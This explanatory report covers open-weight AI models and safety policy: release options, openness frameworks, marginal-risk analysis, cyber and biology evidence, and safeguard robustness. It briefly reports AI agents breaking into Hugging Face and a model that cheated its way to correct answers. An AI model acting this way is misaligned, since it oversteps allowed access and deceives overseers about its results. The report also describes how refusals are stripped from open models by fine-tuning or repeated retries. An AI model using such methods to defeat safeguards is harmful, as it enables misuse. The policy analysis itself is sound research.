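# AI Safety Policy and Open Models: Whether They Conflict, and How Convenings Find Common Ground

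## What are open models, safety requirements and convenings?

An organisation that trains an artificial-intelligence model has to decide how other people can use it. Many developers keep the model on computers they control and answer requests through a website or a programming interface. Others release open models, which anyone can download, run and change. The developer cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them. Some of the safety requirements that researchers and legislators have proposed, such as watching for misuse and withdrawing a dangerous product, depend on the developer being able to do both. People who work on AI policy therefore disagree about whether safety rules must restrict open publication. Several institutions have held convenings, or organised meetings of experts, to see how much of that disagreement they could resolve.

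### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, describe them as the values that specify how a model turns an input (a description of a picture, say) into an output (the picture). During training, a program runs the model over a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does its tasks better. Using the trained model also requires its architecture, which is the code that lays out its structure, and inference code, which runs it. The need for inference code is a minor obstacle, since other programmers can write their own. Training is the expensive part. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, and anyone who obtains the weights gets what that money produced.

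Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further, usually on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. Developers use the same technique to make their models refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to undo the refusals. Seger and colleagues judge that a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to fine-tune a model, although finding suitable data for a harmful purpose may be harder. Some developers also let customers fine-tune models through a service, where the developer can inspect the data customers submit. Nobody can do this when a customer fine-tunes a private copy.

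Using a model through a service means sending each request to the operator's machine, where the operator can filter it, record it, or close the user's account. Someone who downloads a model chooses where it runs and where any filtering happens. Running a large model this way can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest downloadable models of the time, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors in early 2025. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, required about $256,000 worth, while the company itself charged $1.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of that model's output. Smaller models that DeepSeek derived from its larger ones ran on a personal computer. Because of such costs, users often rent cloud machines or pay a hosting company to run a model that they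 could legally download. A hosting company can monitor its customers, but open weights let a user who wants to avoid monitoring run the model on their own hardware.

### The range of release options

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. These levels reflect both how much outsiders receive and when they receive it. For example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between the steps. By the end, anyone could download all four. A staged release can lead to open weights, or it can stop at any earlier point if the evidence points to harm.

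Under structured access, a developer keeps a model's weights private but lets chosen outsiders use the model in defined ways. Toby Shevlane, who introduced the term, defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" (quoted in the forum post *To open-source or to not open-source*). In his account, the controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. For example, an auditor might be allowed to fine-tune a model through a special interface without receiving a copy of it.

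*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a recent case. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The table compares Mythos with other models at the main steps. The fully closed and staged examples are older, partly because outsiders may not know that a fully closed model exists.

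| Release option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected outputs | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher, as first announced |
| Structured access | Defined uses, for chosen people or organisations | Select users, monitor them, end their access | Anthropic's Mythos (2026) |
| Public service | Use through an app or programming interface | Monitor, change filters, close accounts, shut the model down | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
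| Staged release | Access that widens step by step | Delay or cancel the next step | OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) |
| Open weights | A copy to run, alter and pass on | Publish a newer version and hope that people adopt it | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
| Open-source AI | The weights, the code, information about the training data, and a free licence | The same as for open weights | The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo |

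The sharpest dividing line for safety policy is whether a model's weights are public. Zhang, drawing on earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of models with public weights: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Some of these properties are why people want open models and the rest are why others fear them, but a developer who publishes weights gets all five at once.

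A developer can also take a middle course by sending weights only to approved people, but this has worked poorly. Meta gave the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case in 2023, and a week later the weights were circulating online. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its developer had opened a hosted version, before the planned publication of its weights. Solaiman still considers such restrictions useful because they create some obstacle, but restricting access to a downloadable file offers much weaker protection than restricting access to a service.

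The developer makes the decision at each of these steps. Two proposals would change that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer tiers of access according to what a user wants to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for developers to tie release to concrete, testable safety criteria and defer release when a model cannot meet them. The choice matters more because downloadable models no longer lag far behind closed ones. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

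### Two ways to define openness

In February 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the first Columbia Convening. Its purpose was to work out what "open" should mean for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and subdivides each. The datasets include the text a model first learns from, the examples used for fine-tuning, and people's rankings of its answers. The code includes the programs that clean the data and train, evaluate and run the model. The weights also come in several forms, since a developer may save intermediate versions during training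 or compress the final one.

A developer can open any of these parts and keep the others private. Researchers can search open training data for hate speech and bias. Intermediate weights help scientists study how abilities develop during training. Developers elsewhere can use the final weights to adapt the model to a local language. Basdevant and colleagues add documentation, licence and safeguards as attributes that any component can have.

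Basdevant and colleagues also separate the model from the system around it. The model runs on chips, drivers and storage, and it sits inside a product with a user interface, standing instructions to the model, content filters and usage logs. They hold that safety belongs to the whole system, because a model alone lacks the contextual information needed to distinguish misuse from ordinary use. This is a good argument against judging a model by its weights only. It also creates a difficulty for open release, since a person who downloads the weights does not get the rest of the developer's system, including its filters and logs. The paper does not resolve this difficulty. Its appendix lists, among the disputed topics, how to handle the risk that people strip the guardrails from a model with widely available weights, and whether developers should open the most advanced models at all.

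A revised version by François and colleagues, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2026 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. The framework supplies a vocabulary and leaves developers and regulators to make the trade-offs case by case. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), by one of the co-authors, stresses that the framework prescribes no correct level of openness.

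The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set itself a different task. Its Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0 of which came out in 2024, draws a line. To count as open-source AI, a system must come with the freedom to use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Those freedoms mean little without the materials that a person needs to change the system, so the developer must also supply the following:

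- the model's parameters, including its weights
- the complete code for training and running the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system

The third item was the contentious one because some critics wanted developers to share all the training data. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that developers often can't legally share data they can legally train on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It therefore asks for a detailed description of any data that can't be shared.

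The two approaches treat Meta's Llama 2 differently. Meta called the model open source, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate terms and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models. Volunteers testing the Open Source Initiative's draft definition failed Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2, and passed OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, though the organisation says these results are not certifications. Someone applying the Columbia framework would instead record Llama 2's downloadable weights, undisclosed training data and restrictive licence, without passing or failing it. The two efforts are still allied. The Open Source Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, co-wrote the Columbia paper, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* traces the definition's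 list of components partly to Mozilla's analysis.

A regulator can't use either text to judge how dangerous a model is, and the Open Source Initiative explicitly treats responsible development as a separate conversation. Llama 2 and OLMo differ greatly in what an outsider can learn about them, but their developers have equally little power to withdraw them after release. The narrower term "open-weight model", which means any model whose weights anyone can download and run, therefore suits most safety questions better than "open source". Legislators who grant relief to "open-source" models have to specify whether they mean open-source or open-weight models.

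### Kinds of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a developer's duty to reduce the risks of a model, and it may come from a statute or from the developer's own promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies adopted the practice of publishing frontier safety policies, which Zhang describes as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold of dangerous capability, the company applies a safeguard it named in advance. Seven kinds of requirement recur in the debate.

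- Testing obliges the developer to find out, usually before release, whether a model can help people do serious harm, for instance by building weapons or breaking into computer networks.
- Publishing a safety plan means telling the public how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, as California's law SB 53 demands of the largest developers.
- Reporting incidents means notifying an authority when a model has contributed to serious harm or a dangerous failure.
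- Monitoring use requires whoever operates the model to look for misuse and act on it.
- Recall requires the developer to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from the developer in court.
- Licensing forbids a developer to build or release certain models without a permit from a public authority (a different thing from the copyright licence that accompanies a published model).

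Governments have so far favoured the lighter requirements on this list. Zhang finds that, on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, they have mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures. Seger and colleagues wanted them to go further where the stakes are high enough, with options including liability, licensing and fines. Monitoring and recall are difficult for developers who publish weights, so testing matters more, because a developer who cannot correct a mistake after release has to catch it beforehand. Testing may not be adequate for this. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

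### What a convening is

A convening is a meeting of invited people who have a stake or expertise in a question. Its organisers want it to produce a shared result, usually a document. At Columbia, a small group wrote a background paper, the participants met for a workshop, and some of them then wrote up the framework.

A public consultation works differently from a convening. When the United States Commerce Department asked for comments on open models in February 2024, anyone could reply, respondents did not have to listen to one another, and officials alone decided what to make of the replies. The two forms can inform each other. Mozilla (2024) announced that its submission would highlight findings from the Columbia meeting, and Meta, Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology also referred to the meeting in theirs.

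Negotiators can commit the governments or firms that sent them, and they trade concessions to reach a text that binds them. People at a convening rarely have that authority and give up nothing by agreeing, so they can speak more candidly, but their agreement is weaker. The organisers also choose who attends. The participants at Columbia came largely from open-source companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society, so their common ground was not a settlement with the people who wanted to restrict open models.

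### How the dispute began in 2023

Those people had made their case a few months earlier. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for download, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered their best models only as services. According to *To open-source or to not open-source*, the argument grew heated when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, campaigned for open release and people in AI safety reacted reflexively. One camp pointed to the benefits of open-source software, while the other warned about what could go wrong.

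The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the paper by Seger and colleagues that September. Its central claim is that for some highly capable models they expected in the near future, "open-sourcing may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". By extreme risks they mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They also make qualifications that later disputes often left out. They grant that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits up to then, and that models of the time had arguably not reached the dangerous level. They say a risky model should stay closed "at least initially", since society may later become able to cope with it. In the meantime, they recommend staged release and structured access as ways to secure many of the same benefits.

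The reply, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, came in late October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Camille François of Columbia drafted it with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir, and more than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026). The statement concedes that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary ones and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The signatories reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent society-wide harm, and they warn that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

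The two texts conflict less than their reputations suggest. Seger and colleagues did not propose proprietary control as the only path, and the signatories acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models. The two sides disagree mainly about whether access helps attackers or defenders more. Seger and colleagues accept that openness favours defenders in ordinary software, because they can find flaws and repair them. They expect openness to favour attackers in very capable models, because flaws in a model take longer to research, repairs are seldom simple, and nobody can make the holders of old copies install them. The joint statement relies on past experience with technology in general and offers no evidence specific to AI models, while Seger and colleagues were forecasting what later models would be able to do. In 2023, neither side could cite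 a measurement of how much danger a published model had added.

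## Does releasing a model's weights add risk?

The argument that releasing a model's weights adds risk has four premises. A release is irreversible, users can remove the safeguards built into the model, the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies, and a capable model helps people who want to cause harm. Each premise has good evidence behind it, but opponents also have a serious objection to each.

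### The four premises and the objections to them

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that nobody can recall the copies of a published model. One objection is that permanence does no harm by itself, since most published models are harmless and even a dangerous one becomes less useful to attackers as defenders adapt. The reply is that developers do not fully know what they are publishing. Testers can miss an ability, and users can later add new ones by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. An open developer therefore has to test a model before releasing it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights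 of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 only after two weeks of testing with selected security partners.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, confirms that people who hold the weights can often undo a model's refusals easily. Sometimes retrying is enough, as when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks and the testers tried again until it complied. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless caution against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, citing research in which customers weakened a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. But only the developer of a closed model can repair a broken safeguard for every user at once, which is why researchers are trying to build safeguards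 for open models that withstand changes to the weights.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the operator of a closed model sees the same request whether a programmer wants to find flaws in code to repair them or to exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubt that operators can reliably identify this kind of misuse. Companies that host open models could also do some monitoring, but an attacker can avoid it by running the model privately.

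Most of the argument depends on the claim that capable models help attackers, because a model that is useless to attackers doesn't need to be recalled or monitored. Sceptics answer that attackers can already get the same help from a search engine, existing hacking software or a closed model. That answer was strong in 2023, when models mostly supplied information, but newer models can carry out much of the work. Irregular, a security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. Still, simulated attacks don't measure how many more real attacks will succeed because Z.ai published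 the weights.

Supporters of open release also argue that closed models cause harm even though their developers control them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, and that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A company can evidently lose control of a model without publishing it. If closed models also cause some harm, the risk of an open release is only the harm it adds. The incident doesn't show that publication is safe, though, since a company can still shut down a model it hasn't published.

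### The marginal-risk method

This extra harm is called marginal risk: the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing it, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI. One of their worked examples concerns people who use image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent:

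1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would misuse the model and how. In this case, individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this purpose. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had also produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove known images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals between them. The software itself runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely.
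4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, which made the process much easier for non-experts. Users could also get around an open model's restrictions easily. Several incidents had harmed real people.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** Stopping the spread of the models was not feasible, because many of them run on a phone or laptop. Action against versions made specially for this purpose was feasible.
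6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing the models that are already out, even if later ones have strong safeguards. They can also share the pictures through encrypted channels.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that defending against it looked hard. But they judged that open models added little marginal risk when used to find flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for this for years, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. Nobody can recall a released model in either case, so irreversibility alone cannot explain why the two judgements differ.

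They then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, which covered targeted email scams, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. One was the 2023 paper by Seger, Dreksler and others that had argued for keeping some future models closed. Six of the seven studies had incomplete analyses. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't by itself establish that open models have increased the danger to society. It can't establish that the danger is small, either. *Beyond the Binary* similarly notes that nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open model, but says this is not evidence of safety.

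The method's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer can use it to estimate how much a release would add to a known danger, but still has to decide whether the benefits justify the added risk.

### A worked example

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Basdevant and colleagues summarise an earlier policy brief, by some of the same researchers, that names closed models and pre-existing technology as two possible baselines.

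Suppose that criminals try to break into hospital networks 1,000 times a year, and that 2% of the attempts succeed. A developer then publishes a model that raises the chance of success to 3%. Defenders use the same model to repair their networks and prevent some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The added harm, in successful attacks per year, is:

*added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the release − chance without it) − attacks that defenders prevent thanks to the release*

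If defenders prevent six attacks, the release adds 1,000 × 0.01 − 6 = 4 successful attacks a year. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline is older technology | 10 | 6 | 4 more attacks succeed |
| Same, but defenders make better use of the model | 10 | 15 | 5 fewer attacks succeed |
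| Baseline is a closed model that already gives attackers a 2.8% chance | 2 | 1 | 1 more attack succeeds |
| Baseline is older technology, and attempts rise to 1,500 | 25 | 6 | 19 more attacks succeed |

Both gains shrink when the baseline is the closed model, because attackers and defenders were already getting help from it. An analyst who measures the attackers' gain against closed models and the defenders' gain against older technology will make the release look safer than it is. The last row needs a small change to the formula because the number of attempts is no longer constant. Attackers now succeed in 3% of 1,500 attempts, which is 45 successes, compared with 20 before. A cheap model may do more damage by attracting new attackers than by making existing ones more skilful.

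### Ten small risks can add up to a large one

A regulator who correctly assesses each release can still miss the combined risk of many. Suppose the rule allows any release that adds no more than five successful attacks a year, compared with what is already available that day. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises attackers' chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. Assume for simplicity that defenders gain nothing. Each release then adds four successful attacks a year, so all ten comply. Together they raise the chance of success from 2% to 6%, and the number of successful attacks from 20 to 60 a year.

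This happens because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The regulator could instead measure every release against the situation before the first one. The second release would then break the limit, because it brings the total to eight. But this rule can be unreasonable for a developer who decides late, since once nine models are public, keeping the tenth closed prevents only four attacks out of 60. Although a developer has good reason to look at what its own model adds, a regulator writing a rule for everyone needs to look at the total early, because nobody can withdraw the first nine models once the problem is obvious.

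Closed models can also change the baseline. If open models always trail the best closed ones, an open developer can always point to a more capable closed model and claim to have added nothing new. The strength of that claim depends on the evidence that attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards.

### Attack and defence in software

Defenders gain most in software, because a developer who finds a flaw can fix it and send the fix to every user. For example, Anthropic used its Claude model to scan nearly 6,000 files of code from Mozilla's Firefox browser and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla later worked with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* cites Mozilla's figures that the model helped to find and fix 271 flaws in a single release, 180 of them rated high in severity. Firefox's security fixes rose from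 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Some of the flaws could let an attacker escape the sealed compartment where the browser runs web pages. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that such flaws are very hard to find by fuzzing, the older technique of feeding a program unusual inputs until something breaks.

Both of these models were closed, so the Firefox results support giving capable models to defenders, which a developer can do through structured access. The argument for open weights is that most defenders will never be on a company's list of approved partners. Less evidence supports this argument, and much of it comes from interested parties. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high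 in severity. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Defenders are vulnerable between the publication of a repair and its installation. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. Anthropic says that this used to require scarce expertise, and that Mythos Preview, working alone, built attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, showed that an open model could do similar work. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A critic of Delangue's argument in The Next Web says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

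This weakens the judgement that Kapoor and colleagues made about software flaws in 2024. They assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The first assumption may still hold for Mozilla, but it is doubtful for a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff. There is also now some evidence of real attacks. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This one case doesn't show that the attackers needed open-source tools, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

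### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders with access to the best closed models can start repairing flaws before open models catch up. The lag between closed and open models is roughly how much time defenders have.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it, then averaged the gaps between the two dates. The open models scored eight points lower on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

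The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated re-runs used to represent uncertainty. If the researchers had required a strictly higher score, the gap would have been six months. They think the true gap is probably larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

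AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capabilities. Its researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded novices to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The researchers also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results. Its range for most of 2025 was six to ten months. One attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't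 get as far.

AISI cautions that the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success on them doesn't mean success against a well-protected company. It adds that the open models may be slightly stronger than they appeared, because the researchers made no special effort to get the best out of them. AISI also warns against using the result to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

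Later tests give a mixed answer on that last point:

- The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attack tasks, The Decoder reports.
- GLM-5.3 came much closer. Anthropic found that it built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in such comparisons.
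- Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on its cyber index in October 2026 and placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Memorisation may also distort scores of this kind. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model may do worse on private code it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models.

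These measurements compare what models can do. They don't measure marginal risk, which also depends on how many people attack, how many attacks succeed and what defenders do in the meantime. Both sides can cite a short gap between closed and open models. People who want restrictions can argue that it gives defenders only a few months to prepare, while people who favour openness can argue that an open release adds little risk if a closed model offered the same abilities half a year earlier. The second argument assumes that attackers could use the closed model for attacks, and a capability test can't show whether they could.

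### Biology and the trial with novices

Biological defences take much longer to deploy than software updates. After a new pathogen appears, scientists have to identify it and develop a vaccine or treatment, which then has to be tested on people, manufactured and distributed. This can take years, even if a model speeds up the research. A gap of four to seven months between closed and open models therefore helps biological defenders far less than it helps browser developers.

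The severity of the worst outcomes also matters, because even a small increase in their probability can add many expected deaths. Suppose that one group a year tries to start a pandemic, and that an open model raises its chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, the release adds an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody could detect such a small change by experiment, so researchers study whether a model helps with easier steps that an attacker would have to complete.

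For a long time, researchers mostly studied the information that models provide. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. Two studies from that year had found that people with access to a model were not significantly better at gathering the information for an attack than people with only internet access. Kapoor and colleagues added that information may not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which people usually learn by doing it.

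*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus that laboratories commonly use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

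Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

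The transcripts suggest some reasons the help was limited. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants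 were novices, and trained biologists might get more out of the same models because they could recognise wrong answers.

The trial also included no open models, which makes it harder to apply its results to open release. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off. The trial therefore fairly approximates what an open model of similar ability would offer, since users can run open models without such filters. By April 2026 there were open models of roughly that ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly above the 150 scored by GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. But the index doesn't measure laboratory biology, and closed models had improved further by then. To estimate the marginal risk of a release, researchers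 would need to compare a group using the open model, a group using a closed model with its safeguards on, and a group using only the internet.

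## Can safeguards survive open release?

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so a safeguard built into an open model has to withstand users trying to remove it. Refusals, the most common built-in safeguard, usually don't. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, but they have shown this only on fairly small models.

### Why refusals are weak protection in an open model

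Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of them paired with suitable refusals. By then the model has learned most of what it knows from a far larger body of text, and fine-tuning leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called the result a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities. Anyone who has the weights can therefore bring those abilities back with a little more fine-tuning.

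*Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the Financial Times and the safety group Alice got past the safeguards of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes. A broader test followed in August 2026, when researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, built TamperBench, a tool that simulates many kinds of tampering in a standard way. They used it to defeat the built-in safeguards of 21 of the most popular open-weight language models, every one they tested, according to *Tests raise fears open AI models* (University of Waterloo, 2026). One of the researchers, Rambhatla, said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

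Removing a safeguard takes some skill, but only one person has to do it, because that person can publish the altered copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of such "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face. Users also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and warns that standard tests often miss the damage. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

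### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can avoid this weakness by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at EleutherAI or the British AI Security Institute, tested this with biology. They didn't use truly dangerous information. Their target was "proxy" knowledge: facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Their filter worked in three steps:

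1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the sensitive topics.
2. A program searched all the training documents for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
3. A small text-sorting model, which the researchers had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, scored the remaining documents. The program discarded those that scored above a set threshold.

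The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For most of the training, the researchers used a stricter filter that skipped the third step and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text.

To test the filtered models, the researchers started with an existing set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, but found that a program could score 46% just by picking the longest answer. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

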